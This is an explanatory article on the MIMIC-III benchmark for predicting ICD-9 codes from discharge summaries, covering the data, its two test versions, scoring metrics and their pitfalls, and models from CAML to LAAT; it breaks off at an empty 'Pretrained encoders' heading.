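# The MIMIC-III benchmark for assigning ICD-9 codes to discharge summaries: what it measures and where it falls short

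## The task, the hospital data and the two versions of the test

The MIMIC-III coding benchmark is a test of automatic medical coding, which turns a clinician's written account of a hospital stay into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. A model reads the discharge summary of a stay at one Boston hospital and predicts which of about 8,900 codes the hospital's coders recorded for it. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced the version that later researchers adopted. A good score means that a model's predictions agree with those coders' codes for those notes. Whether a hospital could rely on such a model also depends largely on where the notes and codes come from.

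### Summaries, codes and coders

A discharge summary describes a patient's hospital stay, diagnoses and treatment. The responsible physician dictates it when the patient leaves, according to *Notes*, a page of PhysioNet's user guide to an earlier edition of the database. Typical sections cover the chief complaint, past medical history, medications on admission and discharge diagnoses. The writing is terse. For example, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, reproduce a diagnosis list that opens with "CAD now s/p CABG", which means coronary artery disease, now after bypass surgery.

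ICD-9 is the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization maintains. American hospitals used a clinical version until they moved to ICD-10 in 2015. Diagnosis codes have three to five digits. The first three give a category and the rest narrow it. For example, 401 is essential hypertension (high blood pressure without an identified cause), and 401.9 is the unspecified form. Category 410 is a heart attack, with a fourth digit for its location and a fifth for the episode of care. Procedure codes have two digits before the point, as in 96.04, the insertion of an endotracheal tube, which connects a patient's airway to a ventilator. Codes that begin with V cover circumstances other than illness, such as a birth or a vaccination, and those that begin with E cover external causes of injury.

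The *ICD-9-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2011), issued by CMS and NCHS, the two US federal agencies responsible for the system, require coders to use every available digit. Code 410, for example, is invalid without its fourth and fifth digits. The benchmark also requires an exact match, so a model that picks the right category but the wrong last digit has missed one code and wrongly added another.

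Trained specialists, not the treating doctors, assign the codes. The *diagnoses icd* page in the documentation for MIMIC-IV, a successor database from the same hospital, describes them as trained persons who read signed clinical notes. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2024) describe the usual American sequence in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*. Staff add documents to the patient's electronic record during the stay, the attending doctor writes the summary at discharge, and coders then assign ICD codes from the record. Those codes place the stay in a diagnosis-related group, and each group has its own payment rate. Researchers and health authorities also use the codes to count diseases and deaths.

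The work is slow and mistakes are common, which is the standard argument for automating it. In *Towards Automated ICD Coding Using Deep Learning*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2017) say that coding errors and spending on better coding cost the US $25 billion a year. Searle and colleagues give the same figure for the total cost of coding, so it is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

Each stay has one principal diagnosis, the condition found after investigation to be chiefly responsible for the admission. If a patient arrives with chest pain and proves to have had a heart attack, the heart attack is the principal diagnosis. Secondary diagnoses are other conditions that required evaluation, treatment, tests, more nursing or a longer stay. High blood pressure that doctors treat during an admission for pneumonia is a typical example. An old illness with no bearing on the present stay does not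 qualify, even if the summary mentions it.

### The Boston data

MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) holds the records of patients treated in the intensive-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions, plus 7,870 newborns from the years up to 2008. The adults' median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of their admissions ended in death in hospital. Diseases of the circulatory system were the principal diagnosis in 36.6% of adult stays. The discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay (a median of 6.9 days, about two of them in intensive care), but every patient in the data needed intensive care. Outpatient visits, which tend to be simpler to code, are not included.

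Before release, the database team removed names, telephone numbers and other identifying details, using dictionary look-ups and pattern matching for free text. They also shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, keeping the intervals between them intact. Access is free, but *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) limits it to credentialed users who have completed a course on research with human participants and signed a data use agreement. Those users receive the codes for every stay along with the notes, so the benchmark has no hidden test set.

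According to MIMIC's *diagnoses icd* page for MIMIC-III, the hospital generated the codes for billing at the end of the stay. The diagnoses table has columns for the patient, the admission, the code and the code's rank, but none for the document or sentence that justified the code. A model therefore has to learn which words go with which codes from thousands of whole documents, each paired with its full list of codes.

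To build those pairs, Mullenbach and colleagues kept the discharge summaries and left out other notes, such as nursing notes and radiology reports. They joined each stay's summary and any addenda (text added to an earlier report) into one document, which the admission number links to the stay's diagnosis and procedure codes. They then put the text in lower case, removed every token (a word or word-like string) that had no letters in it, and cut documents off at 2,500 tokens. This keeps "250mg" but removes "500", so a model trained on the text never receives a bare laboratory value or blood pressure reading. Later replications found errors in the data preparation.

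### One yes-or-no decision per code

Let C be the set of codes in the data. For stay i and code c, the label y(i, c) is 1 if the hospital's coders recorded c for that stay and 0 otherwise. A model takes the document for stay i and returns a number p(i, c) between 0 and 1 for every code in C. The model predicts code c for stay i if p(i, c) is above a decision threshold. Machine-learning researchers call this multi-label classification because a stay can have any number of codes.

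Mullenbach and colleagues trained their model by minimising the binary cross-entropy, which for one stay is

−Σ [ y(i, c) log p(i, c) + (1 − y(i, c)) log(1 − p(i, c)) ],

with the sum running over all codes c. Each code adds its own penalty, large when the model was confident and wrong. The formula has no term for whether the chosen codes make sense together, or for their order.

An invented summary shows what the decisions look like:

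> A 71-year-old woman with hypertension and type 2 diabetes presented with fever and cough. A chest film showed pneumonia. On day 2 she developed acute respiratory failure and required intubation and 36 hours on the ventilator. Her echocardiogram was normal, and she had no heart failure. She recovered well on antibiotics and continued her home medications throughout. Her discharge diagnoses were pneumonia and acute respiratory failure.

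Suppose the hospital's coders recorded seven codes for this stay. The table lists them, with one code they did not record.

| Code | Meaning | Support in the summary | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486 | Pneumonia, organism unspecified | Discharge diagnosis | 1 |
| 518.81 | Acute respiratory failure | Discharge diagnosis | 1 |
| 401.9 | Unspecified essential hypertension | First sentence | 1 |
| 250.00 | Type 2 diabetes without complication | First sentence | 1 |
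| 96.04 | Insertion of endotracheal tube | "intubation" | 1 |
| 96.71 | Mechanical ventilation for under 96 hours | "36 hours on the ventilator" | 1 |
| 599.0 | Urinary tract infection | None | 1 |
| 428.0 | Congestive heart failure | "no heart failure" | 0 |

The other 8,914 codes also have the label 0. A model can get most of the table right by reading the summary, including the last row, where merely matching phrases would give the wrong answer. The urinary tract infection, however, has the label 1 even though the summary doesn't mention it. A physician may have treated it and documented it in a progress note on day four but left it out of the summary, in which case the coder was right to record it, or the coder may have made a mistake. In either case, a model can get this code right only by guessing, for instance because such infections are common in older women who have been in intensive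 care, and a model that sticks to the text loses a point. Coders also sometimes leave out a condition that the record documents (under-coding), and a model that finds it in the summary is then penalized for a false positive.

### The full-code test

The full-code test scores every code in the data. In their text, Mullenbach and colleagues count 6,918 diagnosis codes and 2,003 procedure codes, a total of 8,921, but their tables give 8,922, which is the number generally used. This is about half of the 17,800 codes that Gan and colleagues count in all of ICD-9-CM.

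Mullenbach and colleagues divided the stays by patient, so that no patient's notes appear in both the training set and the test set. Otherwise a model could match a returning patient's history to an earlier stay and repeat the codes from that stay. Developers train the model on the training set, choose its settings on the validation set, and publish its score on the test set. Mullenbach and colleagues' figures for both versions of the benchmark are as follows.

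| | Full-code test | Top-50 test |
|---|---|---|
| Training summaries | 47,724 | 8,067 |
| Validation summaries | 1,632 | 1,574 |
| Test summaries | 3,372 | 1,730 |
| Codes scored | 8,922 | 50 |
| Mean codes per training summary | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Mean tokens per training summary | 1,485 | 1,530 |

The averages describe the training notes; the test notes are longer and have more codes on average. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean of 1,731 words and 17.4 codes per note in the full-code test set, against 1,434 words and 15.7 codes in the training set. It also reports that the test set contains only 4,085 distinct codes. More than half of the 8,922 codes are therefore absent from the test set, which can show whether a model wrongly predicts them but not whether it recognises them when they apply.

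The test set contains about 30 million yes-or-no questions in total, and the answer is yes for roughly 59,000 of them. Plain accuracy is therefore useless as a measure, because a program that always answered no would score 99.8% without assigning any codes.

### The top-50 test

The smaller version comes from Shi and colleagues, who designed it for a narrower task. Their model had to match diagnosis codes to short phrases from the summary, rather than read the summary itself. They used text-matching rules to extract the phrases under headings such as "discharge diagnosis" and discarded stays where the rules found none. The data contained 6,984 diagnosis codes, many with only a few stays each. They judged this too sparse to train on and kept the 50 most frequent codes. That left 59,302 phrases from 11,523 stays, with 8,066 stays used for training, 1,728 for validation and 1,729 for testing.

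One of their examples, a premature twin, shows the limits of working from the diagnosis list. The list has four entries: prematurity, twin birth, breathing trouble from a temporary lung condition of newborns, and suspected sepsis that doctors had ruled out. The coders recorded six codes. Two of them, 775.6 for low blood sugar in a newborn and V05.3 for a hepatitis vaccination, match nothing on the list. The evidence for these two may well be elsewhere in the summary or in another document.

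Mullenbach and colleagues kept the idea of using 50 codes but changed most of the rest. Their model reads the full summary, and they chose the 50 from diagnosis and procedure codes together. They kept only stays with at least one of these codes, then cut the training set to the size Shi and colleagues had used, for comparability. This discarded many usable summaries. Gan and colleagues found at least one top-50 code in 93.95% of MIMIC-III stays, which suggests that around 45,000 training summaries would have qualified. The test set seems to have been cut for the same reason, since its 1,730 summaries are about half of the full test set and within one of the number in Shi and colleagues. Mullenbach and colleagues print both sets of results in one table, but the results are not comparable because the inputs and the codes differ.

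Gan and colleagues calculated that the 50 codes make up 33.92% of all code assignments in MIMIC-III, and that no stay has all its codes among them. A model with a perfect top-50 score would therefore leave every stay incompletely coded. The top-50 test takes little computing power and is useful for trying out ideas, but it does not correspond to any job that a hospital needs done.

### What the coder does and the model does not

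The full-code test is closer to real coding, but it too leaves out much of the work. The first difference is that the test supplies only the discharge summary. CMS and NCHS instruct coders that "the entire record should be reviewed", and US health-insurance law makes their guidelines binding. Practice can be less strict. Searle and colleagues cite a 2014 review of British hospital trusts in which 48% coded from the discharge summary alone or used it as their main source. It is unknown how often codes at the Boston hospital came from other documents, so it is also unknown what share of the recorded codes a perfect reader of the summary could recover. That share is probably below 100%, and it limits how high any score can be.

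The coder also follows written rules, some of which go against a plain reading of the text. The 2011 edition, in force for the last of the MIMIC-III years, has several that matter for discharge summaries:

- If a hospital inpatient leaves with a "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis, the coder records it as though it were established. For outpatients the rule is the reverse.
- An abnormal test result gets no code unless the clinician has indicated that it matters. Where the clinician ordered further tests or treatment because of it, the coder may ask whether to add it.
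- A symptom that routinely goes with a disease gets no code of its own, so pneumonia does not bring a second code for cough.

Even specialists can get the coding rules wrong. Searle and colleagues, who work in London, write that coders are not allowed to code a diagnosis described as "possible", which is wrong for American inpatients and therefore for MIMIC-III. A model on the benchmark is not given the rules. It can learn their effects from the training examples, and 47,724 summaries may be enough for common situations. But it cannot ask the doctor about an ambiguous note, as a careful coder would.

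Finally, the coder puts the codes in order. The principal diagnosis comes first, and an underlying disease comes before its manifestations, so a diabetes code precedes the code for the eye or kidney damage it caused. MIMIC-III preserves this order, which according to MIMIC affects the hospital's reimbursement. The benchmark ignores the order, and Gan and colleagues recommend that future evaluations restore it. For the invented patient above, a model that returned exactly the seven recorded codes would get a perfect score without indicating whether pneumonia or respiratory failure was the reason for her admission, even though the payment can depend on which it was.

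## How the scores are computed and what each one rewards

The benchmark's usual formulas all start by comparing the codes a model predicts with the recorded codes, but they pool the results differently. The same predictions can score 0.84 by one formula and 0.05 by another, so a published score means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it. A change that raises one score can also lower another.

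### Precision, recall and the two kinds of F1

For a code c, let TP(c) be the number of test notes for which the model predicted the code and the coders recorded it (true positives). FP(c) is the number of false alarms, where the model predicted the code and the coders did not record it. FN(c) is the number of misses. Then

precision(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FP(c))

recall(c) = TP(c) / (TP(c) + FN(c))

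F1(c) = 2TP(c) / (2TP(c) + FP(c) + FN(c)).

Precision is the share of the model's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the recorded codes that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is closer to the lower one. If 40% of patients had hypertension and a model predicted it for every patient, its recall would be 1.0, its precision 0.40 and its F1 0.57.

Suppose a model reads 100 notes and there are only three codes to assign.

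| Code | Notes with the code | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 40 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Heart failure | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0.60 |
| A rare aneurysm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Micro F1 adds up the counts for all codes before applying the formula:

micro F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN) = 88 / (88 + 16 + 17) = 0.73.

Macro F1 applies the formula to each code and then takes the plain average over the set of codes C:

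macro F1 = (1/|C|) Σ F1(c) = (0.80 + 0.60 + 0) / 3 = 0.47.

If the model also finds the aneurysm, micro F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.74 and macro F1 from 0.47 to 0.80. If it finds one more case of hypertension instead, micro F1 rises by the same amount, but macro F1 barely changes. A developer who wants a higher micro F1 should therefore work on the common codes, where most of the errors are.

The two scores differ much more when there are thousands of codes. Mullenbach and colleagues calculated the scores for a hypothetical system that is perfect on the 500 most common codes and never predicts any others. Its micro F1 would be 0.842 and its macro F1 0.052. Such a system makes no false predictions, so its micro F1 implies that it finds about 73% of all recorded codes. But it would miss every case of more than 8,000 conditions and procedures, which is easy to overlook if a paper leads with micro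 F1.

### Codes that never occur in the test set

Macro F1 has a further problem on the full-code test. Suppose the example had a fourth code that appears in none of the 100 notes and that the model never predicts. The model has made no mistake on this code, but its F1 is 0/0, so the scoring program has to substitute a value. If it substitutes zero, macro F1 falls from 0.47 to 1.40/4 = 0.35.

The same problem arises with the 54% of codes that never occur in the standard test set. Their recall is undefined, so Sadoughi, Finley and colleagues (2018), in *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention*, reported macro F1 only for the 50 most frequent codes, not for all 8,929 they counted in the data.

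Most researchers kept reporting macro F1. In the replication study *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin and colleagues (2023) concluded that earlier work had calculated it badly, and their correction doubled the scores. The codes missing from the test set are enough to explain a change of that size. If each missing code scores zero, even a perfect model can't get above 4,085/8,929, or 0.46. Averaging over only the 4,085 codes that do occur multiplies any model's score by 2.19.

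The factor is the same for every model, so the old figures still rank models correctly within one study. Macro F1 scores from different studies may not be comparable, because authors still average over different sets of codes. DeYoung, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Entity Anchored ICD Coding*, included only the codes in their test set. Edin and colleagues also introduced the clean split, a division of MIMIC-III that drops the rarest codes and balances the others across the training, validation and test sets. According to *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings* (2024), even the rarest tenth of the codes in the clean split occur between one and four times each in the test set. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) keeps all 8,929 codes, so its macro F1 scores of about 10% to 12% are not comparable with scores on the clean split.

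Even when computed correctly, macro F1 is noisy because of rare codes. If a code appears in only one test note, its F1 is 0 when the model misses that note, 1 when it finds the note with no false alarms, and 0.67 when it finds the note with one false alarm. Because macro F1 weights every code equally, one lucky guess on such a code counts as much as hundreds of correct decisions about hypertension.

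### Scores for ranked lists

A model can also rank the codes for a note from most to least likely, and a coder could work down the list. Precision at k measures how good the top of that list is:

precision at k = (recorded codes among the k highest-scored) / k,

averaged over the test notes. Mullenbach and colleagues considered precision at 8 their most informative score, since it matches a tool that shows a coder a fixed number of suggestions. They also reported precision at 15, which is close to the average number of codes per stay.

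The choice of k limits the score. The invented pneumonia patient in the previous section has seven recorded codes, so her precision at 8 can be at most 7/8, or 0.875. A patient with 20 recorded codes can have a precision at 8 of 1.0 even though the top eight predictions miss 12 of them. Recall at 8 would be 0.40 for that patient, because it divides by the number of recorded codes instead of by k. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) criticizes studies for reporting both measures at inconsistent values of k, which makes their results hard to compare.

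AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is usually the highest number in a results table. For one code, it is the chance that a randomly chosen note with the code gets a higher score than a randomly chosen note without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Macro AUC-ROC averages this over codes, and micro AUC-ROC pools all note-and-code pairs.

The trouble is the number of easy negatives. Take a code that applies to 10 of the 3,372 test notes. Suppose the model ranks 34 notes without the code above all ten that have it, and the other 3,328 below them. Each positive note then outranks 3,328 of the 3,362 negatives, and AUC-ROC is

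3,328 / 3,362 = 0.99.

Someone who works down this list reads 34 wrong notes before reaching a right one. Once they have found all ten right notes, their precision is 10/44, or 0.23.

The failure shows up in average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the positive notes. Here the ten positive notes are at positions 35 to 44, so the precisions run from 1/35 to 10/44 and their mean is 0.13. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of average precision over many lists.

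Sadoughi and colleagues rejected AUC-ROC for this reason in 2018 and reported the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Mullenbach and colleagues' results support this decision, since a simple logistic regression had a micro AUC-ROC of 0.937 but a micro F1 of only 0.272. Gan and colleagues make the same argument using PLM-ICD, which is built on a pretrained language model and was the best model that Edin and colleagues replicated. On all three MIMIC splits tested, its macro AUC-ROC was above 95% and its MAP was below 70%.

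The gap is real, but the two figures may not weight codes in the same way. Gan and colleagues describe MAP as an average over codes. Researchers also often average over notes, ranking the codes for each note, which gives frequent codes more weight. A paper that reports MAP should specify which average it used.

### Decision thresholds

F1 requires yes-or-no predictions, so someone has to choose the decision threshold. Gan and colleagues point to several studies, including the one that introduced the benchmark, that set it at 0.5 without giving a reason. That is usually too high for F1, even though 0.5 is the point at which a code becomes more likely than not.

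Micro F1 is twice the number of correct predictions divided by the sum of the number of predicted codes and the number of recorded codes. If a model makes one more prediction, with probability p of being right, the numerator grows by 2p on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore rises on average whenever p is greater than half the current F1. In the example of 100 notes, micro F1 is 0.73, so adding a code with a probability above about 0.36 should improve it. For a model with a micro F1 of 0.56, the best threshold is near 0.28. This assumes the model is well calibrated, meaning that codes given a probability of 0.3 are right about 30% of the time.

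Sadoughi and colleagues found that their network, at a threshold of 0.5, tended to predict fewer codes than the coders had recorded, because even the most frequent code occurs in only 37% of training notes. They then removed parts of the model one at a time to test how much each contributed. Without the component that reads phrases of several different lengths, recall fell from 50.2% to 43.8% and precision rose from 63.0% to 68.6%. Micro F1 dropped from 0.56 to 0.53, but precision at 8, which needs no threshold, hardly changed. They attribute the poor F1 partly to the fixed threshold, since the best value for the reduced model was a little below 0.5. The F1 scores alone would therefore overstate the component's contribution.

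Edin and colleagues found that leaving the threshold untuned significantly lowered the scores of most models. For each model, they chose the single threshold that gave the highest micro F1 on the validation set. This makes comparisons fairer, and anyone who compares models on F1 should tune the threshold at least this much. Gan and colleagues object that using one threshold for all codes still ignores differences in how common the codes are and how serious a mistake on each one is.

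Costs change the answer a great deal. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, predicting a code is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which means when

p > A / (A + M).

The threshold should be 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to miss a code or to suggest a wrong one. Mullenbach and colleagues prefer high precision for a tool that shows a coder a short list of suggestions. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* argues for high recall, because searching a whole record for a missing code takes longer than striking out a wrong suggestion. The second argument is stronger as long as a coder checks every suggestion, but it fails if the codes go straight onto a bill. Gan and colleagues note that insurers and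 authorities may treat some coding errors as fraud, so a code the record doesn't support can cost more than a missing one.

A separate threshold for each code would allow for such differences, but the standard validation set is too small to set them all. Sadoughi and colleagues found only 3,012 distinct codes in it, so about two-thirds of the codes have no positive example from which to set a threshold.

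### Scores for whole stays

Auditors who check human coders often ask how much of each patient's coding was right. Two scores express this for a stay with predicted set P and recorded set R:

exact match = 1 if P = R, and 0 otherwise

Jaccard score = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|.

The Jaccard score and exact match are computed for each stay and then averaged over stays. Suppose a model finds six of the pneumonia patient's seven codes, misses the urinary tract infection and wrongly adds heart failure. The predicted and correct sets share six codes and contain eight distinct codes between them, so the Jaccard score is 0.75, while the exact match is 0 because the sets differ.

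For any one stay, the Jaccard score J and F1 are related by J = F1 / (2 − F1). F1 is higher unless both are 0 or 1. For example, an F1 of 0.86 corresponds to a Jaccard score of about 0.75. Comparing a model's F1 with a human coder's Jaccard score therefore makes the model look better than it is.

Exact match is harsh on long lists. A model that had an independent 95% chance of getting each of 16 recorded codes right, and never added a wrong one, would get only 44% of stays completely right. Edin and colleagues replicated six models, and none got more than 1.1% of stays exactly right. Gan and colleagues still want researchers to report exact match. A single error means that a human coder has to review the note again, so an almost correct list may save no work. Gan and colleagues also recommend the Jaccard score, because some codes matter more than others and partial overlap can still be useful,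 but the score gives every code the same weight.

### The order of codes

None of the scores so far depends on which code comes first, but DeYoung and colleagues proposed measures that do. They had professional coders re-annotate 236 MIMIC-III summaries with codes from ICD-10-CM, the successor to the American version of ICD-9, and mark one code as primary for each summary. Precision at 1 is the share of summaries for which the model's top code is the primary one.

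Their other measure, NDCG@12, scores each of the first 12 codes by importance and position. The primary code is worth 7 points, a secondary code 1 and an irrelevant code −1. The measure divides the points for the code in position i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. They stop at 12 because a professional claim form has room for 12 diagnoses.

Five of the pneumonia patient's seven codes are diagnosis codes. If a model returns exactly those five but ranks respiratory failure first and pneumonia (taken here as the principal diagnosis) second, its F1 for the diagnoses is 1.0 and its NDCG@12 is 0.75.

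AUC-ROC can miss a large difference in ranking, which matters when choosing a model. Two of DeYoung and colleagues' models had the same AUC-ROC on the MIMIC-III notes, 88.94%, and similar micro F1 scores of 60.6% and 63.0%, but one ranked the primary code first in 13.6% of notes and the other in 40.9%. The test set had only 22 notes, so this is a difference between three notes and nine.

Marcou, Berti-Equille and Novelli (2024), in *Creating a computer assisted ICD coding system*, object that coders would find NDCG hard to interpret. They propose RE@R (rank errors at recall) as a number that anyone in a hospital's coding department could understand. It counts the wrong codes a coder passes in the ranked list before finding a fraction R of the right ones. If six of the pneumonia patient's seven codes fill the first six places and the seventh, urinary tract infection, is in place 40, RE@80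 is 0 because the coder reaches 80% recall before meeting a wrong code, and RE@100 is 33. This count translates fairly directly into time spent. But it treats a wrong principal diagnosis and a wrong minor one alike, so it complements NDCG and can't replace it.

### Near misses

ICD-9 codes are arranged in a tree, so some wrong codes are closer to the correct one than others. Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *CoPHE*, give an example where the correct code is 425.0, endomyocardial fibrosis. A model that predicts 425.3, a related disease of the heart's lining, gets the same penalty as one that predicts 305.1, tobacco use disorder.

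An older remedy adds every code's ancestors to both the predicted and the recorded set, then computes F1 as usual. If a model predicts 425.0 and the record has 425.3, both sets gain the category 425, which counts as a match. But a set holds each ancestor only once, so the method can't capture how many codes a model predicted within a family. That number matters because some codes exclude each other. For example, a patient can have only one of the hypertension codes 401.0 (malignant), 401.1 (benign) and 401.9 (unspecified).

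CoPHE (count-preserving hierarchical evaluation) keeps the numbers. If a model predicts x codes under some ancestor for a note and the coders recorded y, then for that ancestor

TP = min(x, y), FP = max(x − y, 0), FN = max(y − x, 0).

Falis and colleagues work through a case in category 364, which covers disorders of the iris. The model predicts 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41, and the recorded codes are 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9. Only one code matches exactly, so ordinary F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. When the codes' ancestors are added as a set, category 364 counts as a single match and F1 is 0.57. Under CoPHE, the category has three matches and one false alarm, and overall F1 is 0.63.

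They then scored three models on the top-50 test. Each model's F1 was between 2 and 3 points higher under CoPHE than under ordinary scoring, and the models' order stayed the same. Near misses made little difference there, perhaps because few of the 50 codes are closely related. The effect was larger in Gan and colleagues' results for the clean split, which has thousands of codes. PLM-ICD's Jaccard score was 44.0% on full codes and 52.8% when only the first three digits had to match. Even so, most of its errors were outside the right category.

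Other work distinguishes near misses from more distant errors in different ways. The Weak Hierarchical Confusion Matrix, described in *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022), separates confusions within a family of codes from confusions outside it. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) distinguishes siblings, which share a parent in the ICD-10-CM tree, from cousins, which share a grandparent. *Dr. Assistant* (2026), on a model that questions patients to reach a diagnosis, gives a credit of 1.0 for the exact ICD-10 code, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as the shared part of the code gets shorter.

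Distance in the ICD-9 tree is a poor guide to how much an error matters. Lu, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning*, point out that the Jaccard score between "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" is zero although both are diabetes. To train their model, they replace it with a similarity based on how many changes would turn the tree for one set of codes into the tree for the other. That makes sense for teaching a model which notes are alike, but it would be misleading as a measure of safety. The ICD-9 codes for uncomplicated type 1 and type 2 diabetes differ only in the last digit, yet a patient with type 1 can't survive without insulin and most patients with type 2 can.

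### Clinical and financial harm

The 7-to-1 weighting in NDCG@12 comes closer than any of the other measures to reflecting how serious an error is, but DeYoung and colleagues chose those weights by hand. Human reviewers can judge seriousness more directly. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), experts found that the model often had the right clinical idea but the wrong exact code, and the study concludes that automated scores alone can't establish whether a system is fit for use. A billing claim needs the exact code, but a researcher counting heart attacks may need only the category.

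A hospital could measure the financial effect of coding errors fairly simply by running the predicted and recorded codes through the software that assigns each stay to a payment group, then comparing the payments. Clinical harm is harder to measure because it depends on how the codes are used later. Missing the aneurysm in the example may make no difference to a patient whose doctors already know about it, but a later doctor who relies on the coded history could overlook it.

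## Model comparisons from 2018 to 2026

Published micro F1 on the full-code test rose from 53.9% in 2018 to 62.1% in 2026. Most of the models that produced this rise use label-wise attention, which weights the words in the note separately for each code. Mullenbach and colleagues introduced it in CAML (Convolutional Attention for Multi-Label classification), the model they published with the benchmark. CAML improved on its predecessors by more than any later design has.

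### How label-wise attention works

The evidence for a code is often a short phrase, and different codes depend on different phrases. A plain convolutional network, one of the baselines for CAML, condenses the whole note into a single list of numbers and uses that same list to predict whether each of the 8,922 codes applies. CAML makes a separate summary of the note for each code, in five steps.

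1. Each word becomes a vector of 100 numbers. A program called word2vec computes these vectors in advance from the discharge summaries, giving similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts.

2. A window of 10 words slides along the note. At each position n, the model combines the vectors in the window, x(n) to x(n+9), into a new vector of 50 numbers that represents the phrase:

   h(n) = g(W ∗ [x(n), …, x(n+9)] + b).

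In this convolution step, ∗ is the convolution operation, W and b are learned and shared across all positions, and g is a nonlinear function.

3. Each code c has its own learned vector u(c). The dot product u(c) · h(n) measures how relevant the phrase at position n is to the code. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

   α(c, n) = exp(u(c) · h(n)) / Σₘ exp(u(c) · h(m)).

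4. The weighted average of the phrase vectors is the code's own summary of the note:

   v(c) = Σₙ α(c, n) h(n).

5. A second learned vector β(c) and an offset a(c) turn the summary into a probability:

   p(c) = σ(β(c) · v(c) + a(c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the invented pneumonia patient's note had only three phrases, their relevance scores for code 96.71 (mechanical ventilation for under 96 hours) might be 4 for "36 hours on the ventilator", 2 for "required intubation" and 0 for "continued her home medications". The weights would then be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the summary for 96.71 would consist mostly of the ventilator phrase. The weights for code 401.9 would be different, ideally with most of the total on "hypertension". If the last step gave z = 2 for the ventilation code, its probability would be 0.88.

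On the full-code test, CAML had a micro F1 of 53.9%, against 41.9% for the plain convolutional network, 41.7% for a recurrent network (which processes the words in sequence) and 27.2% for a logistic regression on individual words. CAML's micro F1 was higher on procedures (60.9%) than on diagnoses (52.4%). Its precision at 8 was 70.9%, against 58.1% for the plain network, so on average between five and six of CAML's top eight codes were right. Its macro F1 was only 8.8%, about twice the plain network's 4.2%.

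Extra size doesn't explain CAML's gain over the plain network. CAML has 6.14 million parameters, while the plain network has 9.86 million because the hyperparameter search gave it ten times as many filters. About 5.2 million of CAML's parameters are in its word vectors. Each code has 101 parameters of its own: 50 for u(c), 50 for β(c) and one for the offset.

CAML lost its advantage on the top-50 test, where it scored 61.4% and the plain network scored 62.5%. Mullenbach and colleagues suspect the cause was CAML's settings, which they had tuned on the full-code test and reused. It may also be that a single summary of the note is good enough for assigning 50 codes but not thousands, and later results with a different kind of network support this explanation.

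### Longer phrases and wider context

CAML's window has a fixed width, but the phrases that justify codes vary from one word to a clause. MultiResCNN, introduced by Li and Yu (2019) in *ICD Coding from Clinical Text Using Multi-Filter Residual Convolutional Neural Network*, uses six window widths from 3 to 25 words. It also has a residual block, which runs the phrase vectors through further convolutions and adds the result to a transformed copy of the original vectors, so each position draws on more of the surrounding text.

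On the validation set, a version of MultiResCNN with a single filter width, equivalent to CAML, had a micro F1 of 50.8%. Using six widths raised it to 54.5%, and adding a residual block raised it to 56.1%. With a single width, two or three blocks were no better than one. On the test set, MultiResCNN's micro F1 was 55.2%, only 1.3 points above CAML's published score, and its macro F1 was slightly lower than CAML's.

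Even a 25-word window can be too narrow. In *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020) give the example of V10.46, the code for a personal history of prostate cancer. The code depends on both "past medical history" and "prostate cancer", but the first may be the heading of a long list and the second may come much later in it. Their model, LAAT, replaces the convolution with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes information along the note in both directions. The vector for "prostate cancer" can then include information from the heading.

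LAAT also changes how a code scores each position. CAML uses u(c) · h(n), while LAAT uses

u(c) · tanh(W h(n)),

where W is a learned matrix that all codes share. The extra layer can transform the text into a form that is easier to match against codes. LAAT's micro F1 was 57.5%, averaged over ten training runs.

Vu and colleagues then swapped parts between the two models to find out which change mattered. LAAT scored 58.1% on the validation set, but only 43.8% with CAML's attention in place of its own. CAML with LAAT's attention scored 52.9%. The 14-point drop in LAAT is larger than the whole gap between CAML and the plain network, but a part's contribution in one model is a poor guide to its contribution in another. When Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022), in *PLM-ICD*, made the same swap in a stronger model, the difference was 1.7 points. CAML's attention may have worked badly with LAAT's recurrent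 network, or with settings chosen for LAAT's attention.

### Pretrained encoders

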